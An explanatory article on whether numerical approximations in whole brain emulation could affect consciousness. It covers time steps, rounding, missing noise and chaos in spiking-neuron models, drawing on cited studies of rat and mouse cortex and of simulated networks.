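# Whether time steps, rounding and missing noise could prevent consciousness in simulated brains

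## What does it mean to run a brain in steps on a digital computer?

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer, faithfully enough that the model works as the original did. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Philosophers disagree about whether the model would be conscious, and much of their disagreement is about whether anything but living tissue can have experiences. However good the scan, a digital computer only approximates a brain. It advances time in steps, rounds the numbers it stores, and either leaves out the brain's randomness or imitates it with a formula. Even if a computer could be conscious, these approximations might by themselves remove or alter consciousness in a model whose neurons and connections are all correct.

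### A neuron as an equation

A neuron is a cell that signals electrically. The voltage across its outer membrane rises and falls as signals arrive from other neurons. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre to the cell's synapses, which are its junctions with other neurons. There, the spike usually triggers the release of a chemical, the transmitter, which slightly raises or lowers the next cell's voltage.

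Real neurons have elaborate branches and dozens of kinds of ion channel, the protein pores that let charge through the membrane. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a newsletter essay on simulated fly brains, explains that most models built from a map of a brain's connections start from something much simpler, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It shrinks the cell to a single point with a single voltage, V, which obeys

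τ dV/dt = −(V − E) + RI

Here dV/dt is the rate at which the voltage changes, and E is the resting voltage, to which V returns when no input arrives. I is the incoming current and R the membrane's resistance, so a steady current would eventually raise the voltage by RI above rest. The time constant τ, often 10 to 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly V responds. The term −(V − E) is the leak, which pulls V back faster the further it is from rest. When V reaches the threshold, the program registers a spike, resets V to a lower value and, after a short delay, adds current to every neuron downstream.

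The equation holds at every instant, and there are infinitely many instants between now and a second from now. A program has to pick some of them. The simplest way is Euler's method, which treats the rate of change as constant for one short time step, Δt, and moves the voltage along in a straight line:

V(t + Δt) = V(t) + (Δt/τ) × [−(V(t) − E) + RI(t)]

At each time step, the program updates every neuron, checks for spikes, delivers them, and repeats. A common step is 0.1 milliseconds, which means 10,000 updates per neuron for each simulated second.

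The error is easy to see in a single neuron that rests at −70 millivolts and fires at −50, with a τ of 20 milliseconds and a steady input for which RI is 25 millivolts. The exact solution is −60.16 millivolts after 10 milliseconds. Euler's method gives −60.14 with a step of 0.1 milliseconds and −59.97 with a step of 1 millisecond, so a step ten times longer makes the error about ten times larger. The exact solution reaches the threshold at 32.19 milliseconds. With the 0.1-millisecond step, the program records the spike at 32.2 milliseconds, because it checks for spikes only at the end of each step. More accurate update rules exist, and some programs solve this particular equation exactly between inputs, but their spikes still fall on the grid of time steps unless the programmer adds code to calculate spike times within a step.

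### Four approximations, with the wiring correct

A wiring diagram, or connectome, lists which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. It enters the equation through I, since the current into one cell depends on which other cells have just fired. If the diagram is wrong, the program solves the equations of a different network. The approximations at issue here are of a different kind. To isolate them, we have to assume that the model has the correct wiring, as well as the correct strength and delay of every synapse and the correct electrical properties of every cell. Mineault points out that a connectome supplies neither these synaptic details nor the cells' electrical properties.

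Time steps are the most obvious approximation. The model has no states between one update and the next, and events that should fall between two updates are shifted to one of them. Halving the step reduces this error. But if the model lacks a connection that the brain has, finer steps only bring the program closer to the behaviour of a network without that connection.

Finite precision works in much the same way. The usual double-precision format keeps about sixteen significant decimal digits, and single precision keeps about seven. Binary formats cannot store 0.1 exactly, so a time step of 0.1 milliseconds is very slightly off before the simulation begins. Each neuron still receives input from the right neurons, but the amounts are wrong somewhere in the last digits. Using more digits makes the error smaller.

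Unlike the errors from time steps and rounding, missing noise can't be corrected by more computing. In a living brain, ion channels open and close at random, and a synapse sometimes releases no transmitter when a spike arrives. The equation above has no term for this randomness, so running it twice from the same state with the same input, on the same machine and in the same order of operations, produces the same spikes. A programmer can add pseudorandom numbers, which pass tests of randomness, but a deterministic formula generates them from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed gives the same run. A simulation can lack noise even if its wiring is correct, because a connectome shows where a synapse is but doesn't determine whether it will release transmitter on a given occasion.

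Modellers also replace some continuous processes with simpler ones. The integrate-and-fire neuron, for example, reduces the cell and its branches to a single point and replaces the spike's waveform with a threshold and a reset. Chemical models often track the concentration of a substance and ignore its individual molecules. Of the four approximations, this one is closest to a wiring error because it changes the equations themselves, though the connections can still all be right. Fixing it requires a more detailed model.

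A fly model from early 2026 combines most of these simplifications. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the San Francisco company Eon Systems describes connecting about 140,000 integrate-and-fire neurons, with roughly 50 million synaptic connections, to a virtual body. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds, which the company acknowledges may be too slow for some behaviours. The company also says the model omits the computation within a neuron's branches and the variety of ion channels, and largely omits learning and hormonal changes.

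The standard account of how much detail a model can leave out and still be a model of a particular brain comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that set most of the field's vocabulary. It relies on scale separation, meaning that if small-scale processes differ enough in size or speed from larger-scale ones, a model can describe the larger scale by its own rules and leave out the smaller one. Engineers can predict a laser's light without following its atoms, for example, but turbulent fluids have no such separation, so a model of them has to include the small scale. The roadmap assumes that brains have a suitable separation at some scale but does not show it, and its evidence is mixed, since stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's sensory decisions. An informal poll at the workshop behind the roadmap put the required detail between spiking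 networks and models that also track ion channels and metabolites. Two participants thought that the states or positions of protein complexes might be necessary, at least at first. The choice of level also limits the time step, because each level has its own characteristic speed.

### Simulation, emulation and the ladder of success

Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for a model that reproduces a system's outward results and "emulation" for one that also reproduces its internal causal workings, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory from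 the same causal trace that the writer's brain would use or report that there was none.

Realistic behaviour is weak evidence that a simulation emulates a brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a preprint in which Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. The article also reports that Philip Shiu, head of engineering at Eon, which had announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, conceded that the company's model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

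The roadmap also defines emulation strictly. It describes the brain by the rule x(t+1) = f(input, x(t)), where x(t) is the brain's complete state at step t and f turns one state into the next. A model simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state and gives nearly the same output for the same input. It emulates the brain if, in addition, its own rule is f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. Because the definition is already in steps, it assumes that a rule from one moment to the next can adequately describe a brain, which some critics of digital minds deny. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that the definition is also too strict for a system in which tiny differences grow, and they propose a looser test tied to the brain's own noise.

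*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* sorts its criteria for success into levels. The lowest levels require only data, such as an inventory of parts, a scan or a database, and emulation begins at level 3.

| Level | Name | What the model has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as waking or slow-wave sleep |
| 4 | Species generic brain emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn |
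| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to one particular brain than to any other |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | Acceptance in a social role, such as a human job |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Subjective experience of the same kind as the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

Level 6b is the one that matters for consciousness. The roadmap lists it, along with 6a and 6c, but doesn't examine any of them. It does suggest that a level 3 emulation of sufficient resolution would also achieve some or all of the higher levels, given "some supervenience thesis", meaning a thesis on which facts about the mind depend on more basic facts. A computer differs physically from a brain however fine the model it runs, so the inference holds only if experience depends on the causal pattern that the model reproduces and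 not on the material that carries it.

Zanichelli and colleagues found meaningful progress in brain emulation only for small organisms (the worm *C. elegans*, the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish), with mouse and human models still at proof of concept. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the first complete wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with over 166,000 neurons, has since gone from preprint to journal publication. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimated in May 2026 that full fly and zebrafish emulations were three to eight years away and a human one a few decades away.

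### Consciousness and moral status

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious if there is something it is like to be that system. There is something it is like to feel pain or taste coffee, but presumably nothing it is like to be a thermostat. Consciousness in this sense is different from intelligence, self-knowledge or merely being awake.

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Someone who slashes a painting wrongs its owner or the public, but not the painting itself. Many ethicists hold that the capacity to suffer is enough for moral status, so a question about the numerical methods used to simulate a brain can also be an ethical question.

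Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material. It goes further than multiple realizability, which Sandberg and Bostrom list as an assumption for level 6b and which holds that different physical systems can have the same mental state. Someone could accept that silicon minds are possible and still insist that the silicon must be built in a particular way. Computational functionalism does not specify how closely a program must track a brain to count as running the same computation, or whether Euler's method at 0.1 milliseconds is close enough.

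People already make confident claims for and against consciousness in simulated flies. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, said his company believes its fly is conscious in a limited way, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d’une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026), a French article that draws on reporting by The Verge. Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious. These simulations are a poor test of whether numerical approximation matters, though, because they leave out so much of the fly's biology. A model could include all of that biology and still run in time steps with rounded numbers.

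### Three ways an approximation could do harm

Approximation could change the exact sequence of states a brain passes through. A rounding error might shift one spike by one time step, which could change whether another neuron fires, and eventually the emulation would be thinking about something different from what the original would have been. How long this takes depends on how fast small errors grow. Whether this does any harm is less clear, because the brain's own noise would also have produced a different sequence if the original had been run a second time. The change would impair consciousness only if consciousness depended on that exact sequence rather than a similar one.

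A change of regime is easier to recognise as damage. A network's regime is its general kind of activity, described by statistics such as how often neurons fire, how irregularly, and how much in unison. If a coarse time step pushed a network from irregular, asynchronous firing into seizure-like synchrony, the model would fail even at level 3 of the ladder. There would also be good reason to expect the model's experience to change or stop, since people commonly lose consciousness in generalised seizures. Errors that always push in the same direction are more likely to cause such a change, because errors that scatter both ways tend to cancel.

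Even if every simulated voltage matched a real brain's to as many digits as anyone could measure, a critic might still say that experience needs truly continuous change, or a physical structure that a clocked processor lacks, and that a list of correct values at successive instants has neither. Smaller time steps, more digits or a comparison of the model's spikes with the brain's would not answer this objection, because the critic rejects computational functionalism itself.

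## How fast do small errors grow in a brain or in a model of one?

The effect of one shifted spike might die out within milliseconds or spread through the whole model, depending on the network. Neuroscientists have mostly studied this to find out whether the exact timing of spikes can carry information, but their method also suits the question here. They add or remove a spike in a living animal or in a simulated piece of cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) and see what changes.

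### How long a prediction holds

A chaotic system can be fully deterministic, so that the same starting state always leads to the same future, and still be unpredictable in practice. Tiny differences grow exponentially until two runs are as different as unrelated ones. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, gives the rate of growth. If two copies of a system start a small distance δ₀ apart, their distance at time t is roughly

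δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

The system is chaotic if λ is positive, and the copies converge if it is negative. A system with many variables has many exponents, one for each independent direction in which its state could be pushed, and a typical small error soon grows at the rate set by the largest.

It is often easier to think in terms of T = 1/λ, the time in which an error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. If we decide how large an error we can tolerate, the time for which a prediction holds is

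t ≈ T ln(tolerance / initial error)

Suppose that T is 20 milliseconds, an illustrative value, and that the tolerance is 1, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated states. With single precision, the initial error is about 10⁻⁷, the logarithm is about 16, and the prediction holds for about 0.32 seconds. With double precision, the initial error is about 10⁻¹⁶ and the prediction holds for about 0.74 seconds.

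Extra digits therefore delay divergence but can't prevent it. Each one adds 46 milliseconds, so nine more add less than half a second, and following the exact path for one minute would take about 1,300 digits. Even in a slower network, with a T of 100 milliseconds, double precision would last only 3.7 seconds.

The formula assumes that nothing else disturbs the system and that errors of different sizes grow at the same rate. The first assumption is false for brains, which are noisy, and the second is false for some networks of spiking neurons.

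### One extra spike in a living brain

London, Roth and colleagues reported the best-known measurement in an animal in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010). They recorded from neurons in living rats' barrel cortex, the region that processes touch from the whiskers. They found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to, and they could detect a rise in the local network's firing rate after a single spike.

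If each of those 28 spikes caused 28 more, there would be 784 in the next round and nearly 22,000 in the one after. Spikes in cortex don't keep multiplying like this, because excitatory neurons also drive inhibitory ones, which stop other cells from firing. But the extra spikes still affect voltages. In a theoretical analysis, London and colleagues calculated that this amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to any stimulus. That is between a tenth and a quarter of the 20 millivolts separating rest from threshold in the previous section's example. They concluded that cortex probably uses a rate code, in which information lies in how often neurons fire and not in exactly when. The alternative was that cortex relies on very large, fast voltage jumps, which they rarely saw.

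A few spikes can also affect what an animal does. Houweling and Brecht (2008), in *Behavioural report of single neuron stimulation in somatosensory cortex*, trained rats to respond when they felt a weak electrical stimulus to the barrel cortex, then triggered short trains of spikes in single neurons. The rats responded more often on these trials than on trials with no stimulation, although on average the stimulation induced a response only 5% of the time. Inhibitory neurons had stronger and more variable effects than excitatory ones. The experiment shows that the activity of one cell sometimes changes whether a rat responds, but because it used several spikes, it doesn't show that a rat would notice a single misplaced one.

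*Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* (Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely such a disturbance spreads in awake mice. The researchers used light to trigger a few spikes in one excitatory neuron at a time while imaging 100 to 300 of its neighbours. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbours had increased their firing, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance at the statistical threshold used. The researchers estimate that more than 450 nearby cells responded, most of them outside the field of view. A machine-learning program could also tell from the neighbours' activity which of up to ten neurons had been stimulated, with about 60% accuracy, but this information disappeared soon after the stimulation ended.

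Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the spread to criticality rather than chaos. A critical network is at the border between activity that dies away and activity that sustains itself, so each spike leads on average to about one more. In their simulations, networks near this border responded to small disturbances much as the mice did. Criticality in this sense concerns how many extra spikes a disturbance causes on average, while chaos concerns whether two runs end up in different states. Two runs can have almost the same number of spikes but in different cells.

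Some evidence suggests that single spikes can also quieten other cells. ECN Berlin, a neuroscience centre, describes an experiment in which one spike from an excitatory cell triggered no spikes in the excitatory cells connected to it. Instead, it made a particular type of inhibitory neuron fire, which then silenced other cells, including excitatory ones. This seems to conflict with the rat result, but it wouldn't make cortex insensitive to small errors, because a missing spike changes the path of the network's activity just as an extra one does.

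All of these experiments are limited because nobody can return a living brain to an earlier state and run it again. We can count the spikes that follow a disturbance, but we can't see what the brain would have done without it. In a simulation, we can run both cases from the same starting state.

### One extra spike in a simulated brain

*Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems* (Izhikevich and Edelman, 2008) describes a model of one million neurons and almost half a billion synapses. It covers the cortex and the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. The model's long-range connections are based on a scan of a human brain, its local circuits on cat visual cortex, and the firing behaviour of its cells on data from rats.

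The researchers needed the model to run without noise, so that any difference between two runs would come from their intervention. At first the model went silent within seconds unless its synapses released transmitter at random. They left this random release on for half an hour of simulated time while the synapses adjusted their strengths, then turned it off, and the activity continued without it. After another half hour they saved the model's state and ran it twice from there, adding one extra spike in a single neuron of the frontal cortex in the second run.

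The two runs looked alike at first, but after an average of 400 milliseconds their overall electrical activity differed by one standard deviation, and the change eventually reached every neuron. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the neuron's type and location made no significant difference. A smaller disturbance, a single excitatory input to one cell, took longer to spread and often had no effect.

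Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure how to interpret this. Individual spikes may be too volatile to matter, so that only statistical patterns of firing count, or every spike may matter because each one helps determine what the brain does next. Their simulation can't show which is right. The answer would determine whether an emulation has to go through the same sequence of states as the brain or only produce the same general pattern of activity.

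### The same cortex, restarted twice

*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) is the most thorough study of divergence. It uses a much smaller but far more detailed model of a piece of the somatosensory (touch) cortex of a two-week-old rat, with 31,346 neurons, about 8 million connections and about 36 million synapses. The neurons have realistic branches and ion channels. The synapses sometimes fail to release transmitter and sometimes release it spontaneously, at rates based on experimental data. Some inhibitory neurons have potassium channels that open randomly, and every cell receives a slightly noisy current.

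They ran the model, saved its complete state, and resumed it twice with different random seeds, so the two continuations had identical pasts and differed only in their noise. They repeated this from 40 saved states and compared each neuron's voltage between the two runs.

Within 20 milliseconds, the average difference between the voltages had passed half the value found between unrelated runs. Similarity decayed with a time constant of 22.7 milliseconds when measured by the size of the difference and 11.5 milliseconds when measured by correlation. A slight trace of the common starting point lasted for up to about 400 milliseconds. The 22.7 milliseconds is a different quantity from the T of 20 milliseconds assumed above, despite the similar value. T describes how one error grows by itself, whereas here the noise kept adding new differences.

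To see whether the network was chaotic without noise, Nolte and colleagues gave two runs the same random numbers and injected one extra spike into one neuron in one of the runs. The runs still diverged, though more slowly than with noise. They also tried a smaller disturbance, a current of one trillionth of an ampere applied to every neuron for 0.1 milliseconds. By their count, this changed the spike times of only about 108 neurons, and most of the affected spikes moved by less than 0.05 milliseconds, half of a typical time step. About three neurons gained or lost a spike. Even so, the voltages eventually differed about as much as in the noisy runs.

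Some of the divergence in this test might have come from the synapses' random numbers. An extra spike makes a synapse draw an extra random number, which changes the numbers it uses for later spikes. Repeating the runs with synapses that use no random numbers gave qualitatively similar results.

To find out how much of the divergence came from the noise itself and how much from the network's response, they recorded all the spikes in one run and then disconnected the neurons, so that a change in one could no longer affect the others. They then delivered the recorded spikes to each neuron at their original times. With the noise on, voltages still diverged quickly but stayed closer together than in the connected network. With the noise off, an extra spike or a tiny current caused only a small disturbance that soon faded. Feedback between neurons therefore makes a single disturbance last.

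By switching the sources of noise on and off, they could also rank them:

| Source of noise left on | Effect on divergence |
|---|---|
| Failed transmitter release alone | Almost the same as with all sources on |
| Random ion channels alone | Much slower |
| Noisy current alone | Much slower |

Any further noise source would have to make voltages fluctuate by about 1 millivolt to speed up the divergence beyond what the synapses already cause. The ranking of ion channels is less certain because the model includes random ones in only 1,137 of its neurons. Nolte and colleagues name ion channels as the most important source of the noise missing from the model, and note that this noise could shift spikes by up to several milliseconds in long axons (a neuron's output fibres).

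They found nearly the same speed of divergence in a model seven times larger, with about 220,000 neurons, and in both asynchronous and synchronous regimes. Izhikevich and Edelman saw faster divergence in larger networks, but did not study this in detail. Both models are far smaller than a human brain, but both diverge within a fraction of a second. To diverge much more slowly, a bigger brain would need some stabilising mechanism that these models lack.

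In the rat model, the brain's own noise also makes two runs diverge well before a rounding error would. Two noisy runs were halfway to being unrelated within 20 milliseconds, while the illustrative calculation gave 320 milliseconds for a single-precision rounding error.

### Precise spikes in spite of chaos

These results are for spontaneous activity, in which the cortex receives no signal from outside. They change when a stimulus arrives. Nolte and colleagues stimulated their model through 310 fibres from the thalamus, using spikes recorded in anaesthetised rats during whisker movements. The fibres delivered the same spikes on every trial, but the synapses stayed noisy.

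During the stimulus, a small group of neurons fired within milliseconds of the same times on every trial. The network was still chaotic. Two runs restarted from the same state in the middle of the stimulus, with different seeds, lost the extra similarity from their shared starting point about as fast as before. But their similarity fell only to the level that the stimulus imposes on any two runs, which was higher than during spontaneous activity.

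The thalamic fibres alone could not explain the reliable response to a stimulus, because they make up only 7% of the connections onto neurons in layer 4 of the cortex and an even smaller share in the layers below. When Nolte and colleagues kept the thalamic input but replaced all other input with recorded spontaneous activity, the response was much weaker and most neurons became unreliable. The feedback that amplifies errors in spontaneous activity also spreads the reliable response.

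The effect depends on the balance of excitation and inhibition. Reliability rose steeply as the model approached a tipping point. Beyond that point, the network produced all-or-nothing bursts and could no longer distinguish between stimuli. The result is an upper limit on reliability because identical thalamic input is an idealisation.

Recordings from mice support it, though. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from excitatory neurons while mice touched objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of spikes came in millisecond-scale periods after a touch began. If the spikes had occurred at random and independently, the variance of the number per touch would have equalled its mean. The actual variance was smaller, and often as small as a whole-number count allows.

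Chaos therefore limits an emulation less when the emulation receives the same sensory input as the original brain. The shared input would probably keep some of its spikes in step with the original's, particularly in sensory areas and just after a strong stimulus. This would help much less if the person were lying in the dark and thinking.

### Networks that absorb small errors

The prediction formula can also be wrong because some networks respond differently to small and large errors. *Reservoirs of Stability* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2011) studied networks of up to 100,000 inhibitory leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the simple type described in the previous section. A steady external current kept the neurons firing. They fired irregularly, as in real cortex, but the network was not chaotic in the usual sense. Apart from shifts along the path itself, every Lyapunov exponent was negative, so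 a sufficiently small error shrank, typically by a factor of e about every 10 milliseconds.

Then they suppressed a single spike. The overall firing rate hardly changed, because one extra spike elsewhere made up for the missing one almost at once. But the network's state diverged exponentially from its original path, at a rate of about 0.9 × K × ν, where K is the number of inputs per neuron and ν is the average firing rate. With 1,000 inputs and 10 spikes per second, the rate is 9,000 per second, so the separation grows by a factor of e about every 0.11 milliseconds. That growth is nearly 200 times faster than in the illustrative calculation.

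Monteforte and Wolf explain the two results by picturing each path as lying inside a narrow tube, which they call a flux tube. An error that stays inside the tube dies out, and an error that leaves it puts the network on a different path. The probability that an error of size ε causes separation is

P = 1 − exp(−ε/ε_ft)

where ε_ft is the typical radius of a tube. An error one tenth of this size has about a 10% chance of causing separation, and an error equal to it has a 63% chance. The radius shrinks as networks grow, in proportion to 1/(√(KN) ν), where N is the number of neurons. A network with a hundred times as many neurons has tubes a tenth as wide.

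In such a network, a rounding error might vanish, and the formula would predict a divergence that never happens. But the network would still be sensitive to a missing spike, or even to one failed synapse, and real synapses fail often. A later paper, *Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017), derives the distribution of tube sizes and suggests studying networks in which many tubes stay wide enough to tolerate noise.

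It is doubtful whether real cortex has flux tubes of this kind, since most of its neurons are excitatory and its spikes do not start instantaneously. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, examined both features using a model neuron in which they could adjust how sharply the voltage turns upwards at the start of a spike. During this upturn the neuron is unstable, and a small input can greatly change when it fires. A sharper upturn makes the neuron more unstable, but for a shorter time.

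As Engelken and colleagues made the spike onset sharper, the largest Lyapunov exponent first rose and then fell. Past the peak, long stretches of nearly stable activity alternated with short bursts of intense chaos, each involving only a few neurons, a pattern they call sparse chaos. In purely inhibitory networks, a sharp enough onset removed chaos altogether. This fits the earlier result, because an integrate-and-fire neuron has no upswing and spikes as soon as it reaches the threshold. But when the excitatory connections were strong enough, the networks stayed chaotic no matter how sharp the onset was. They argue that the biophysics of real cortical neurons produces sparse chaos. If so, T is only an average, and how long a prediction holds would depend on whether the error arises in a nearly stable stretch or during a burst.

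Throughout these changes, the neurons' firing rates and the irregularity of their spikes stayed almost the same. Two models with the same wiring and nearly the same firing statistics can therefore differ greatly in how fast errors grow. A modeller who replaces a detailed neuron with a simpler one could make an emulation much more or much less chaotic than the original brain, and would not notice this from the usual checks on firing rates.

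## What do time steps and rounding do to a simulated network?

In a chaotic network, errors from time steps and rounding will soon change the exact sequence of spikes, but they might not change the network's firing rates or degree of synchrony. The main danger to these averages is biased errors, which always push in one direction and so add up.

### One neuron at three step sizes

The neuron from the first section (rest −70 millivolts, threshold −50, τ 20 milliseconds, steady input worth 25 millivolts) should first fire after 32.19 milliseconds. If the voltage then drops back to rest and starts climbing again at once, the neuron fires 31.1 times a second. The table compares two programs that check for spikes only at the end of each step. One uses Euler's method, and the other solves the equation exactly from one step to the next.

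| Time step | First spike, Euler's method | Error in firing rate | First spike, exact rule | Error in firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 32.2 ms | −0.03% | 32.2 ms | −0.03% |
| 1 ms | 32 ms | +0.6% | 33 ms | −2.5% |
| 5 ms | 30 ms | +7.3% | 35 ms | −8.0% |

Euler's method makes the voltage rise too fast. The true rise slows as the voltage nears its ceiling, but Euler's method keeps the slope from the start of each step until the end. With 5-millisecond steps, its voltage crosses the threshold after about 28.1 milliseconds, which is 4 milliseconds early. The program records the spike only when the step ends at 30 milliseconds, and this delay offsets almost half of the error. The exact rule has only the delay, so it records the spike late. Euler's good result with 1-millisecond steps is luck, because the two errors nearly cancel for this particular input.

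The neuron and its input stay constant, so the error is the same in every interval between spikes. Over a minute, Euler's method with a 5-millisecond step produces 2,000 spikes instead of 1,864. Real input fluctuates, so the true spike times would fall at varying points within a step. But a program that waits until the end of the step to record a spike can only delay it, by half a step on average, so some bias remains. With a 0.1-millisecond step, the delay is about 0.05 milliseconds per spike.

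Euler's lucky result shouldn't count against exact rules. In *Exact digital simulation of time-invariant linear systems with applications to neuronal modeling*, Rotter and Diesmann (1999) compared an exact rule with several general-purpose solvers. The exact rule gave the smallest errors in both voltage and spike timing, and its advantage was most useful at moderate step sizes.

### Order of accuracy

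A numerical method has order p if its error shrinks in proportion to Δt^p. Halving the step halves the error of a first-order method such as Euler's, but divides the error of a fourth-order method by 16. The best-known higher-order methods, the Runge-Kutta family, estimate the slope at several points within the step and combine the estimates.

A careless reset removes this advantage in a spiking neuron, as Shelley and Tao (2001) explain in *Efficient and Accurate Time-Stepping Schemes for Integrate-and-Fire Neuronal Networks*. Suppose a neuron spikes halfway through a step. Its true voltage resets and then rises for the remaining half step, but a simple program puts the voltage at the reset value at the end of the step, which omits that rise. In the example above, the voltage rises at 1.25 millivolts per millisecond just after a reset, so with a 1-millisecond step the program would start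 the next step about 0.6 millivolts too low. This error is proportional to the step size, however accurate the method is between spikes.

Shelley and Tao's remedy is interpolation. The program fits a curve through the voltages at the two ends of the step, estimates when the curve crossed the threshold, and calculates what the voltage should be at the end of the step. They tested this on a ring of 128 connected neurons, each of which spiked about 11 times in one simulated second. Without interpolation, second- and fourth-order Runge-Kutta methods did no better than an improved version of Euler's method. With it, they regained their expected order of accuracy. For six-digit accuracy, the corrected fourth-order method needed a step of 0.5 milliseconds and the corrected second-order method needed 0.01 milliseconds. A first-order method would have needed a step of one nanosecond, or a billion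 updates for each neuron in every simulated second.

The synapse model also limits accuracy. If a spike makes the current into the next cell jump instantly, even the corrected fourth-order method becomes first-order, because the jump falls somewhere inside a step. The method reached fourth order only when the synapse's effect began very smoothly. Shelley and Tao used an especially smooth synapse in their main test, arguing that the biologically important features are how quickly the effect peaks and fades. The large steps they could take therefore depend partly on their choice of synapse model.

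Morrison, Straube and colleagues (2007), in *Exact Subthreshold Integration with Continuous Spike Times in Discrete-Time Neural Network Simulations*, combined an exact rule with spikes that can fall between grid points. They tested it on a single neuron that received about 16,000 random input spikes a second, as a cell in a large network might. When the program forced spikes onto the grid, the error in their timing shrank in proportion to the step. The error shrank with the square of the step when the program estimated the threshold crossing with a straight line, and with the fourth power when it used a cubic curve. The voltage error stopped shrinking at about 10⁻¹⁴ millivolts, the limit of double precision.

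The program had to treat both incoming and outgoing spikes precisely. Exact times for incoming spikes did not help if the program still rounded the neuron's own spikes to the grid, and exact times for outgoing spikes gave only a limited gain if it still rounded the incoming ones.

Morrison and colleagues could not measure accuracy in the same way for their network of 12,800 neurons, because it was chaotic. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digit of the sum and soon produces different spikes, so smaller steps do not bring the network closer to one correct set of spikes. They therefore used the network to measure speed and memory, and the single neuron to measure error. Combining these measurements, they found that the grid was faster if the modeller could accept spike-time errors above 0.023 milliseconds, and the more precise program was faster below that. Their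 comparison does not show whether the grid changes the network's overall activity.

### Synchrony made by the clock

Synchrony is the statistic that time steps are most likely to distort. Morrison's network fired about 163,000 spikes a second, or about 16 in each 0.1-millisecond step. A grid-bound program gives all 16 spikes the same time. It also stores transmission delays as whole numbers of steps, so spikes that left together and have the same delay arrive together. Their targets are then more likely to fire in the same step. In a real network, small differences in timing would spread the arrivals out.

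Hansel, Mato and colleagues (1998), in *On Numerical Simulations of Integrate-and-Fire Neural Networks*, found that Euler's method and the standard second-order Runge-Kutta method need very small steps to reproduce a network's synchrony correctly. They traced the problem to how these methods handle spikes and proposed the interpolation that Shelley and Tao later extended. Krishnan, Porta Mana and colleagues (2018), in *Perfect Detection of Spikes in the Linear Sub-threshold Dynamics of Point Neurons*, treat artificial synchrony as a known problem with any simulation that puts spikes on a time grid.

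A coarse time grid can also destroy or shift synchronous events. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, compared steps of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 milliseconds with a program that calculates spike times exactly. They first gave a single integrate-and-fire neuron the same random input each time. Small differences in voltage usually faded, because the leak erases them. But when the input was strong, they could build up until a spike came noticeably late, disappeared, or appeared where there should have been none. Over long periods the neuron's firing statistics didn't change.

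They then connected 225 excitatory neurons, each to all the others. Now and then, most or all of the cells fired together. Depending on the step size, these events came late, failed to occur, or occurred when they shouldn't have, even though external input provided most of the drive to the cells. The network was harder to simulate accurately than cortex in one way, because it had no inhibition to break up synchrony. It was also tiny, and the result concerns the timing of individual events. It doesn't show that a time step of 0.1 milliseconds changes a network's usual degree of synchrony.

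A program that checks the voltage only at certain moments can also miss a spike if the voltage crosses the threshold and falls back between two checks. Krishnan and colleagues devised a test that catches every such crossing. It moves the threshold backwards through the step and checks whether the neuron's starting state lies in the region the threshold sweeps out. They used this test to count the spikes missed by a program that checks the voltage at each time step and whenever an input arrives. In biologically relevant settings, the program missed fewer than one spike in 100 million.

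For a human brain of 86 billion neurons, each firing once a second, that would still allow several hundred missed spikes a second. Each could change the network's later activity, but transmission failures at real synapses do this far more often. Missed spikes would matter more if they were concentrated in one kind of cell, because they would consistently lower its firing rate.

### When the synapses learn

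All of this assumes synapses keep a fixed strength. In a living brain, many of them change with use, and some models include this through a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse grows stronger if its input arrives shortly before the receiving cell fires and weaker if it arrives shortly after.

Brette and colleagues show how a time step can make a simulation strengthen a synapse that it should weaken. Suppose that three inputs reach a cell within one step. In continuous time, the first two make the cell fire, and the third arrives just afterwards, so the learning rule should strengthen the first two synapses and weaken the third. A program that restricts spikes to time steps treats all three inputs as arriving together at the end of the step and causing the spike, so it strengthens all three synapses.

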